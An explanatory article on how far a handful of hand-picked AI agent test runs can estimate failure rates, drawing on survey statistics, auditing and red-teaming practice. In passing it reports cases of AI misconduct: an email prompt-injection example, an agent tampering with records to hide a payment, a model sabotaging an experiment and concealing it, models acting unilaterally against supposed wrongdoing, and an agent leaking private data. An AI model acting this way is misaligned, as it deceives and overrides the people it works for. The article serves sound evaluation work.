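# Sample or Search: What a Few Hand-Picked AI Agent Test Runs Can Show

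## Two ways to read a handful of agent test runs

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test agents to learn what they can do and how they go wrong. To study failures, a tester often sets up a situation by hand, lets the agent work through it, reads the record and repeats this a few dozen times at most. The result is a small count, such as 2 failures in 20 runs.

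Some people read a failure count from a handful of test runs as an estimate of how often the agent fails. Others read it as the result of a search for failures, which can show that a failure exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. The right reading depends on how the tester got the runs, which published results often leave unclear.

### What a test run consists of

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, distinguish the model, a fixed set of network weights, from the agent, which is that model with tools and an environment to use them in. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent is testing both the model and the software that connects it to its tools and environment.

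A scenario is the starting situation, task and tools that the agent has before a run. A trajectory is one complete run, with every action the agent took and every response it received. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a trajectory as a single sequence:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening instructions, G is what the model generates at each step (including its tool calls), R is what the environment returns, and ⊕ joins each piece to the one before. The model generates each G based on the whole sequence so far, so a web page the agent opens at step 3 can change a payment at step 30.

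The record of a run may not match its outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent can also leave a failure out of its report, for example by wiring money to a stranger and then describing its work as routine.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a typical case. An AI assistant summarises a user's email, and a scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show the user a malicious link. The attack can work because language models often have difficulty distinguishing instructions from the material they are meant to process. The Microsoft team also tests systems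 as ordinary users would, since a system can fail without an attacker.

### Why testers end up with so few runs

Agent runs are long. The UK government's AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts of runs on a set of hacking exercises, and reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that many were as long as a novel. Pilditch and colleagues examined one run in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times.

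Somebody has to read this material, because a final score doesn't show abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to game the test. The reader needs expertise in the subject and has to connect events hundreds of pages apart. Other language models can do part of the reading, and Pilditch and colleagues built their software for that purpose, but they warn that such models can give overconfident judgments and make errors that are hard to check. Even with faster reading, long tests still take time and computing power to run, so evaluators can repeat them only a few times.

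An agent that makes 30 decisions with three options at each has about 200 trillion possible paths through a single scenario. Most of those paths are improbable or differ in ways that don't matter, but testers will see only a tiny fraction of the rest. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on coding tasks and found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that small early differences grow into different strategies.

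### Why two runs differ

Two runs can differ because the tester chose different scenarios, or because the model's output is partly random and the same scenario played out differently.

The random part is larger than one might expect. A model normally draws each token from a probability distribution. Setting the "temperature" to zero should make it take the most probable token every time, but Bjarnason and colleagues still saw results change from run to run at that setting. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which token the model picks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the testers reset the software to an identical state before each run, yet one model's scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, across its four tasks, repeats of an identical set-up produced 53.9% of the variance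 in scores, more than all the differences between set-ups.

Safety failures also vary from run to run. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put agents on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing down a startup and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs of this scenario, so a tester who ran it once could have seen the agent tamper with the records or leave them alone.

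Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources by giving an agent the same questions many times. Write σ_b² for the variance between questions and σ_w² for the variance between repeats of one question. The share that comes from the questions is then

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, this share was 0.304 for GPT-4o with web search, so about 70% of the variance came from repeats. For GPT-5 on the two easier levels, it was 0.745 and 0.774. The share depends on both the agent and the task, so a tester cannot assume it in advance.

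It matters for anyone with a budget of 20 runs. If a tester draws n scenarios at random and runs each T times, the variance of the average result is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT). Twenty scenarios run once each divide both terms by 20. One scenario run 20 times divides only the second, and leaves the tester as ignorant as before about every other scenario. (The formula needs a random draw of scenarios, which a hand-picked set is not.)

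### Twenty runs of a payments agent

Suppose a company plans to release an agent that reads a user's email, browses the web and makes payments. A tester picks 20 runs to examine. A run fails if the agent sends money or data without the user's authorisation. The tester checks the bank ledger and the outgoing traffic, so there is no doubt about which runs failed.

None of the 20 runs fails in version A, but two do in version B. In one, the agent pays a forged invoice, and in the other, it forwards a tax document to an address it found on a web page.

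The tester has not yet said whether the 20 runs covered 20 scenarios or one, whether the emails came from real inboxes or from the tester's own collection of traps, or whether each attempt built on the last. Without those details, readers can't conclude from version A that the agent is safe or from version B that it fails 10% of the time, though either could be true.

On the sampling reading, the 20 trajectories are draws from a defined population of runs, and the aim is to learn how often the agent fails. The population that usually matters is the deployment distribution, which is the mix of scenarios the agent meets in real use, weighted by frequency. The failure rate is the share of those runs that fail, so it is undefined until someone specifies the mix. Two failures in 20 give an estimate of the rate with a wide margin of error, and zero failures in 20 is also evidence about it. The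 rate is worth knowing because even rare failures add up at scale. An agent that fails once per 10,000 tasks and handles a million tasks a day fails 100 times a day, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable. A fair sample can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for.

On the search reading, the tester deliberately looked for failures to learn whether the agent can fail at all. This is also a reasonable aim. If a failure is rare, 20 ordinary inboxes will almost certainly miss it, whereas a red team can design inputs for the particular system it is testing, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A thief will also choose inputs that work rather than sample from the deployment distribution, and will reuse a forged invoice that succeeds. An engineer can start to fix the invoice problem without knowing how many forged invoices are in circulation.

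When test runs come from a search, the count no longer describes the agent alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that an observed rate of harm depends on the model, the method of drawing out the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way of sampling. A change in any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same. Kaur separates the question of whether a model can produce a harmful output under any method from the question of how often it does.

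People confuse the two readings partly because testers have come to use red-teaming for both. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weaknesses and the attacks that exploit them, but testers now increasingly use it to produce percentages.

Even when nobody is attacking an agent, the share of runs in which it does something can be much lower than the share of tasks on which it ever does it. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If those were failure rates instead of success rates, the agent would fail in about a third of its runs, but someone who tried each scenario five times could expect to see a failure in more than half of the scenarios.

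### Rarity, robustness and absence

"It is safe" can stand for at least three claims about the payments agent.

A rarity claim gives an upper limit on the failure rate for a stated mix of scenarios, such as "In the tasks our users bring, the agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than one run in 1,000."

A robustness claim is a claim that the agent keeps behaving as intended across a stated range of conditions or attacks, such as "The agent makes no unauthorised payment even when a skilled attacker has a week to write the emails the agent reads."

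An absence claim has no such limits: "No email or web page can make the agent send an unauthorised payment."

One of these claims can easily be true when the others are false. If forged invoices hardly ever reach the company's users, an agent that pays every forged invoice can still have a tiny failure rate, so the rarity claim would be true and the other two false.

### Exploring with Petri, counting with Bloom

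Testers already separate the two jobs, as two tools from Anthropic illustrate. Petri, released in October 2025, is for exploration. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach if the first finds nothing. A judge model scores the transcripts and passes the most worrying ones to people. In a pilot with 111 such descriptions and 14 models, some models tried to expose corporate wrongdoing on their own initiative, occasionally even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic considers individual findings like this informative regardless of the summary scores.

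Anthropic built Bloom, from December 2025, to count how often a behaviour appears. The researcher names one behaviour, and the software writes many scenarios around it, runs them all and has a judge model score each run for how strongly the behaviour appears. The headline figure is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom leaves out the rewinding, because the count isn't useful if a tester can retry a conversation until it goes wrong. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) recommends using Petri first to discover a behaviour, then Bloom to measure how widespread it is. The tools have kept these roles since being combined. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, in a third version that incorporates Bloom.

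Bloom's figure is still a rate over Bloom's own scenarios, which a model wrote to bring out the behaviour, so it does not estimate how often users will meet that behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ask anyone who cites a Bloom result to also cite the configuration that generated it. Petri's average scores have a similar limit, because they depend on how many of the chosen scenarios could provoke the behaviour, a proportion that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes as "largely arbitrary".

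Lynch and colleagues worked in the same order and on a similar scale to the invented example. They searched with Petri until they had a compelling failure, then stopped changing the scenario and ran it 20 times per model. In one scenario, an agent is ordered to run an AI experiment that it objects to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Lynch and colleagues conclude that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but cannot rank models by rate. They had refined the scenario against only some of the models, so a low count for another model may just mean that they never found the version that would have made it misbehave.

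## Find out how the runs were chosen

Two failures in 20 runs can come from an agent that fails once in ten runs or from one that fails once in a thousand. Let p be the failure rate in real use, and suppose the tester's way of choosing makes a run that will fail k times as likely to enter the test as a run that will succeed. The share of failures to expect in the test is then

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

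With k = 1 this is p, so the count estimates the failure rate. The expression is 10% both when p = 0.1% and k = 111 and when p = 0.001% and k = 11,111. If a tester goes from 20 runs to 20,000 without changing how they choose them, the observed share gets closer to this expression, which differs from p when k is above 1.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States show how badly this can go, because official counts of first doses supplied the true answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys with those counts. One recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its margins of error contained the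 official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The error of any such average is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the spread of answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving the answer in question. A random draw keeps ρ close to zero. With some 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, a ρ of only 0.01 makes the error about as large as in a random sample of ten people, which is roughly where Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook survey in April 2021. Nobody who ran that survey was trying to find vaccinated people. A red team is trying to find failures, so it wants the equivalent of ρ to be as large as possible.

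Testers never report k and usually cannot know it, but they can report their procedure. Readers can tell whether anyone can infer a rate by asking five questions about that procedure, in order.

### What population did the tester have in mind?

Some testers state that they did not set out to estimate failure rates. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file systems and lasting memory, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. They wanted to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, so they did not design their case studies to yield a percentage.

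A tester who does want a rate has to write the population down. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a format for this, which they call a probabilistic threat model. They developed it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. It has three parts:

- Success criteria, s, which assign 1 to a response that counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 to any other.
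- A goal distribution, D, which gives the frequency of each thing an attacker might want.
- Conditions, C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

Together with a rule for combining several attempts at one goal, these parts define the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number should estimate. With one attempt per goal it is

α = Pr(s = 1), for a goal that comes from D and an attack under C.

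For the payments agent, s could be 1 whenever money or data leaves without the user's authorisation. D could be 70% attempts to get a forged invoice paid and 30% attempts to steal documents. C could let the attacker send five emails but not see the agent's replies. The format also works without an attacker. D is then the mix of tasks users bring, and C is the tools and permissions the agent has in ordinary use.

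In practice, testers never have D itself, only a set of prompts that stands in for it, and they rarely have s, only a person or a model that judges responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Its creators had reported that attacks on two OpenAI models succeeded more than 80% of the time in the political activities category. Of the ten prompts in that category, there was only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Much of the reported success may therefore have been models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

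The source of the scenarios can also leave out the cases that matter. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, explains that auditors can't find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a tester who draws scenarios from a log of completed tasks will never see the tasks that the agent abandoned halfway.

### What chance did each scenario have of selection?

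Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, define a probability sample as one in which every unit in the population has a positive chance of inclusion. To draw conclusions about the population from the sampling procedure alone, an analyst must also know those chances for the units in the sample. The chances need not be equal, because the analyst can adjust for the differences. If one scenario was ten times as likely to be included as another, its result gets a tenth of the weight.

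Giving runs unequal chances of selection is useful when failures are concentrated in a small part of the traffic. Suppose 99% of the payments agent's runs are routine and the other 1% contain untrusted instructions, meaning instructions to the agent from someone other than the user.

| Part of the traffic | Share of runs | Failure rate | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 |
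| With untrusted instructions | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| All | 100% | about 0.1% | about 1,010 |

Twenty runs from the whole traffic have a 98% chance of containing no failures, while twenty from the risky part should contain two on average. Someone who takes two failures in 20 runs as the agent's overall failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of about 100.

A tester who knows the traffic shares can correct for this. The overall rate is

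0.01 × (failure rate in the risky part) + 0.99 × (failure rate in the routine part),

so two failures in 20 risky runs contribute 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. This needs a random draw within the risky part. Twenty traps of the tester's own invention estimate the failure rate on the tester's traps, and the 1% share is not the share of those.

The formula's second term, which covers routine work, is easy to drop because nobody expects much to go wrong there, but it has a weight of 0.99. If the agent fails in 1% of routine runs, perhaps because it sometimes pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, and routine runs produce nine-tenths of all failures. Twenty clean routine runs would not rule this out, since an agent with a 1% failure rate has an 82% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. The assumption that an agent that can handle hostile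 email can also handle ordinary email needs its own evidence.

The routine part may also contain mislabelled risky runs. Say the company uses a filter to find untrusted instructions, and the filter misses half of them. The traffic labelled routine then fails about once in 2,000 runs instead of once in 100,000. A tester who samples only the flagged runs and assumes the rest are fine will report half the true rate.

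Traffic shares also go out of date. If people learn that the agent pays forged invoices and the risky share rises from 1% to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 0.5% even though the agent hasn't changed. A report that gives the two rates separately stays useful after the shares change.

Test runs can miss failures that are common in deployment if the scenarios that cause them had almost no chance of selection. Kaur gives an example that needs very little mathematics. Call the test distribution Q and the deployment distribution P, and suppose the agent fails on every scenario in some region A and on no others. Region A can be as rare as one likes under Q and as common as one likes under P. If A has a probability of one in a million under Q and 99% under P, a tester has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, but the agent then fails in 99% of its real work. Observing zero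 failures under Q puts a limit on the failure rate under Q, but not on the rate under P unless some assumption links the two distributions.

One possible linking assumption is a cap on how much more common any scenario is in deployment than in the test. If no scenario is more than B times as common, the failure rate in deployment is at most B times the failure rate under the test distribution. Suppose the payments tester takes half the runs from each part of the traffic. Routine runs make up 99% of deployment but 50% of the test, so B is about 2 (0.99/0.5). The expected failure rate in the test is 5%, which caps the deployment rate at about 10%. This cap is correct but loose, and reweighting gives a much closer estimate. If the tester takes all the runs from the risky part, routine scenarios have no chance of selection, so no finite B exists and this method gives no cap.

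Real test sets do seem to differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the collections scored 0.18 within themselves and 0.057 against the real queries. Kaur warns against reading too much into this, because the queries come from ordinary users and the collections could still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public corpus of real attacks that could be used to check.

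### Did earlier results shape later choices?

In one of the case studies by Shapira and colleagues, the testers placed private details in an agent's mailbox and had an outsider ask for them. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. One failure in these two attempts doesn't establish a 50% failure rate, because a tester who has been refused once chooses the next request with that refusal in mind.

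In cases like this, Kaur argues, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each informed by the last, has run only one trial, which is the whole campaign. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Counting each probe as a separate trial multiplies the sample size by the number of probes, and Kaur expects this to be the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such statistics in their own favour.

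Shared state is a particular problem with agents. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested kept memory files and could edit their own operating instructions, so one researcher's conversation could change the agent that the next researcher used. The team also upgraded the software that ran the agents partway through the two weeks. Twenty researchers working on six such agents may provide far fewer than twenty independent trials.

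A tester can use early results to guide the search and still get a clean count by then keeping the scenario unchanged and counting only new runs. Lynch and colleagues did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, running each finished scenario 20 times per model. Those runs are proper repeats, but of scenarios that were kept because they produced failures.

### When did the testing stop?

If a tester stops at the first failure and reports one failure in N runs, the reported rate will be too high on average. For a true failure rate p, the average of 1/N is

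−p ln p / (1 − p),

which comes to about 26% when p is 10%. Lucky early finds pull the average up, and the tester never runs the further trials that would pull it down again. In version B of the payments example, two of 20 runs failed. If the tester had planned on 20 runs, the natural estimate is 2/20, or 10%. If the tester had planned to stop at the second failure, and it came on the twentieth run, the unbiased estimate is 1/19, or about 5%. The runs are identical in both cases, and only the tester can tell the reader which it was.

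Stopping because the money has run out does no such damage if the budget did not depend on the results. It is safest to publish the rule beforehand. Kaur asks evaluators to register, before anyone decides on deployment, the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria.

### Which runs are missing from the report?

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven case studies and then five in which the agents resisted, such as a refusal to help with a forged email. They report only some of the unsuccessful attacks, so eleven out of sixteen is not the agents' failure rate, and they do not present it as one. Leaving out unsuccessful attacks would make an estimate of that rate invalid, but it does not affect their purpose, because a single successful attack shows that the attack is possible.

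Omissions can also make an agent look safer. Suppose a team runs 20 trials, finds a failure, blames the set-up, and runs 20 more. An agent that fails in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of completing a set of 20 without a failure. Over five sets, the chance of at least one without a failure is 48%. If the team reports only that set, the most dishonest thing it has done is discard runs it called faulty.

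Crashes and timeouts also need a rule, and auditing has a good one. When an auditor cannot examine a sampled item, for example because the paperwork is missing, PCAOB allows the auditor to leave it unexamined only if treating it as an error would not change the evaluation of the sample. Otherwise the auditor must find another way to get the evidence. If 20 agent runs include two failures and three crashes, the failure rate is between 2/20 and 5/20, depending on how many crashes count as failures. If the release decision would be the same at either rate, the crashes do not affect it. PCAOB also asks auditors to consider why items were unavailable. This is useful for agent runs too, because an agent may crash on exactly the inputs that confuse it.

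### What auditors and software testers do

Auditing standards limit what auditors can conclude from hand-picked items. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor can test every item in an account, select specific items, or draw a sample. The specific items may be ones that look suspicious or unusual, or that have a history of error, much as a red team picks its scenarios. Results from these items "cannot be projected to the entire population". Under New Zealand's version of the international standard, reissued by the country's External Reporting Board (XRB) in January 2026, such a selection also provides no audit evidence about the remaining items. The board that writes the international standard opened a consultation on proposed changes in August (IAASB, 2026).

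When auditors choose items by judgement, they count the errors they find at face value. Suppose an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor multiplies by 20 and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the list. If the auditor had instead picked 50 suspicious items and found the same $3,000, they would add only $3,000 to the total. Auditors can combine the two methods by examining all the riskiest items, sampling from the rest, and projecting only to the part they sampled. A tester of the payments agent could likewise run every known scenario with a transfer above $50,000, sample the remainder, and list the red team's findings without a percentage.

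Auditors are less strict than survey statisticians about random selection. The PCAOB accepts "haphazard" selection, which uses no random mechanism, as long as every item could be selected and the auditor can expect the sample to be representative. A tester might meet that standard by haphazardly picking 20 tasks from a log, but not by writing 20 emails designed to fool the agent.

Software engineers draw a similar line for a different reason. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish operational testing, in which inputs arrive as they would in use, from debug testing, in which the tester goes looking for bugs. Write U(t) for the chance that input t comes up in use. The program's failure probability is then

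θ = Σ U(t), summed over the inputs on which it fails.

A tester who draws inputs according to U can use the share of tests that fail to estimate θ. If the tester selects inputs any other way, the chance of a failure in testing "bears no necessary relation" to the chance of a failure in use.

None of this makes debug testing inferior, because engineers also test in order to improve the program. The simplest model that Frankl and colleagues analyse has one cause of failure, which the engineers remove completely once they have seen it. Let q be the chance of hitting it in one operational test and d the chance in one debug test. After T tests, the expected failure probability of the delivered program is

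q(1 − q)^T with operational testing, and q(1 − d)^T with debug testing.

For the payments agent, q = 0.1%, d = 10% and T = 20. Operational testing lowers the failure probability only to about 0.098%, while debug testing lowers it to 0.012%. So the company gets a safer agent from the red team, but it cannot calculate the new failure probability from the red team's results.

The model favors debug testing because it assumes that fixes always work and that the program always does the same thing with the same input. The second assumption doesn't hold for agents. When a program has several causes of failure, Frankl and colleagues show that the method that finds the most failures can leave the program less reliable than another method would, because the failures it finds may hardly ever occur in use. They also note that debug testing may be the only hope of improving a program whose failures are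 already very rare, but that it cannot demonstrate that the program has become that reliable. Only operational testing could demonstrate this, and it would take an infeasible number of tests.

### When a model of the selection can rescue a hand-picked set

Auditors forbid projecting results from hand-picked items to the rest. Survey researchers, who increasingly have to work with volunteers, have looked for conditions under which it might be acceptable. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2013) held that inference needs a theoretical basis and explicit assumptions. Brick (2014) likewise accepts that samples with unknown selection chances may support inference, but only as far as the model's assumptions hold.

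The usual model estimates each unit's unknown chance of selection from its recorded features, then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, describes the true chances as "unknown (and unknowable)" and the assumptions as strong. The main assumption is that, among units with the same recorded features, those in the sample do not differ systematically from those outside it. The vaccination surveys show how this can fail. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. But a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round did weight by education, race, age and sex, and its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high.

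For agent tests, correcting the sample by weighting is most plausible when the tester chose runs by convenience. Suppose the 20 tasks came from colleagues who were willing to share their inboxes, and engineers are over-represented. The tester can weight the runs by job and type of message, using the company's figures for its actual users. The result assumes that the email of engineers who shared their inboxes resembles that of other engineers, which others can check. The tester also needs some runs from every kind of user, because weighting can't make up for a group with no runs.

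The same method fails if the tester wrote each email because it looked likely to fool the agent. The emails were then selected for something close to the outcome itself, which recorded features such as sender, length and language do not capture. Two emails can match on all of these features and still differ greatly in how likely they are to fool the agent.

How much the bias matters also depends on the question. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination but objects to summarizing a survey's value in one number. It argues that for deciding where to send resources, the survey was as useful as a random sample of thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. A hand-picked set of agent scenarios might similarly be good enough to show which of two email formats causes more trouble, but useless for estimating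 the overall failure rate.

When weighting is out of reach, a tester can at least state how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. If a share x of the test runs failed, the formula at the start of the section turns round into

p = x / (x + k(1 − x)).

Ignoring chance variation, two failures in 20 imply a failure rate of 10% if k is 1, about 2% if k is 5, and 0.1% if k is 111. A tester who can defend the claim that k lies between 1 and 5 can report a useful range, from about 2% to 10%. A red team usually can't put an upper limit on k, so its count is compatible with a failure rate arbitrarily close to zero. It may not be able to defend a lower limit of 1 either. If real attackers are better than the testers and k is only 0.1, the same count implies a failure rate of 53%.

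## If the runs are a sample: estimating a failure rate

Suppose the tester of the payments agent has good answers to all five questions. The tester drew 20 tasks at random from those users bring, fixed the number in advance, gave each run a fresh copy of the environment and reported every result. Then k is 1 and the count estimates the failure rate p. The remaining error comes from chance, and it is large with 20 runs.

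### No failures in 20 runs

In version A of the example, all 20 runs succeed, so the estimated failure rate is 0/20, or zero. But the agent may still fail sometimes, so it is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without making 20 successes out of 20 very surprising.

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

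(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 20 runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 20 successfully. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 13.9% has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 20 runs.

A shortcut called the rule of three replaces the formula with 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples above 30, though even with a sample of 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact formula's 14%.

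Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, who had begun to publish series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They collected reports of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare keyhole surgery the method of choice based on a single such series.

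An upper bound is good enough if it is below the failure rate the tester can tolerate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false signals in 20 components and the same upper bound of 13.9%. The protocol had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, so the verdict was "safety confirmed". That tolerance would be far too high for a payments agent, since it would allow misdirected money in up to one run in five.

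The 95% means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will put it below the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below 13.9% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed about the agent before the test.

Some reports give a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. For 0 failures in 20 runs, its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or 16.8%. Someone comparing two reports needs to know which kind each uses before concluding that one agent did better.

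### Two failures in 20 runs

In version B the estimated failure rate is 2/20, or 10%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval applies the reasoning above to both ends. Its upper end is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which two or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. Here the interval runs from about 1.2% to 31.7%, or about 12,000 to 317,000 failures in a million runs.

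The textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −3% to 23% here. For 0 in 20, it gives an interval of zero width. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often agents do damage when operating networks, avoids the shortcut for this reason and uses the exact interval or another that works well near zero.

The intervals for versions A and B overlap a great deal. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure and a 26% chance of failing at least twice. If a company tested two agents, got version A's results from one and version B's from the other, and bought the first, it could easily have been choosing between agents with the same failure rate.

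### Bringing in what is already known

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. A common family of priors is Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After r failures in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and its mean is

(a + r) / (a + b + n).

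This mean is also the probability that the next run fails.

Setting a = b = 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every failure rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely before the runs. The posterior mean failure rate is then 1/22, or 4.5%, after 0 failures in 20 runs, and 3/22, or 13.6%, after 2 failures. After 0 failures, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 13.3%, close to the confidence bound of 13.9%.

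The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one successful run and one failed run. In version A, that imaginary failure is the only failure counted, so the 4.5% estimate depends heavily on it. The prior also assigns a 50% chance that the agent fails more than half the time, which is implausible for a product nearly ready for release.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that when there are no failures, the choice of supposedly neutral prior can change the answer considerably. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard alternative, the mean after 20 clean runs is 2.4% and the 95% point is 9.0%. Both figures shrink towards zero as a and b do.

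To remedy this, Winkler and colleagues use a prior that reflects real knowledge. In their example, a dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, more than ten times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior centred on the old dye's risk, with a 95% probability that the new dye is at most five times as risky. After the 167 patients, there is a 95% probability that the new dye's risk is at most 0.11%.

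A tester can do the same for an agent. Suppose an earlier version failed in about one run in 200, and the tester represents this record as Beta(1, 199). After 20 clean runs of the new version, the estimated failure rate goes from 0.50% to 0.45%. This estimate is sensible if the new version resembles the old one, but it depends almost entirely on the old version's record. A company that wants to release the agent also has a motive to choose a favourable record, so a report should give the prior and the plain confidence bound next to the estimate.

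The Bayesian 95% point, or credible bound, also differs in its guarantee, which limits the probability of error for someone who accepts the prior. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike a confidence bound, it does not limit how often the method will be wrong at each possible true failure rate.

### A bound is a poor forecast

People sometimes use the upper bound from a test with no failures as an estimate of the failure rate, because this seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues explain how this can backfire, using a case from one of their own families. A newborn, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives, and so far it had given none. The rule-of-three bound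 was a pessimistic figure for the false-positive rate, so using it made illness look less likely. It gave a 1.8% chance that Casey was ill, compared with 5.3% using the Bayesian mean, which was based on what experts knew about the test.

Combining separate bounds also gives too pessimistic a result, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose each payment has three stages that fail independently: reading the invoice, checking the supplier and sending the money. A tester runs each stage 20 times without a failure, so the 95% upper bound on each stage's failure rate is 13.9%. If all three stages failed at that rate, 36% of payments would fail. But the chance of 60 clean results is the probability that a whole payment succeeds, raised to the power of 20, so the 95% bound for the whole payment is also 13.9%.

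### Failure rates that 20 runs cannot detect

An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.8% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. The table shows this chance for other failure rates, and how many runs without a failure would bring the 95% bound down to each rate. Kaur gives the run counts for rates of 1% and below.

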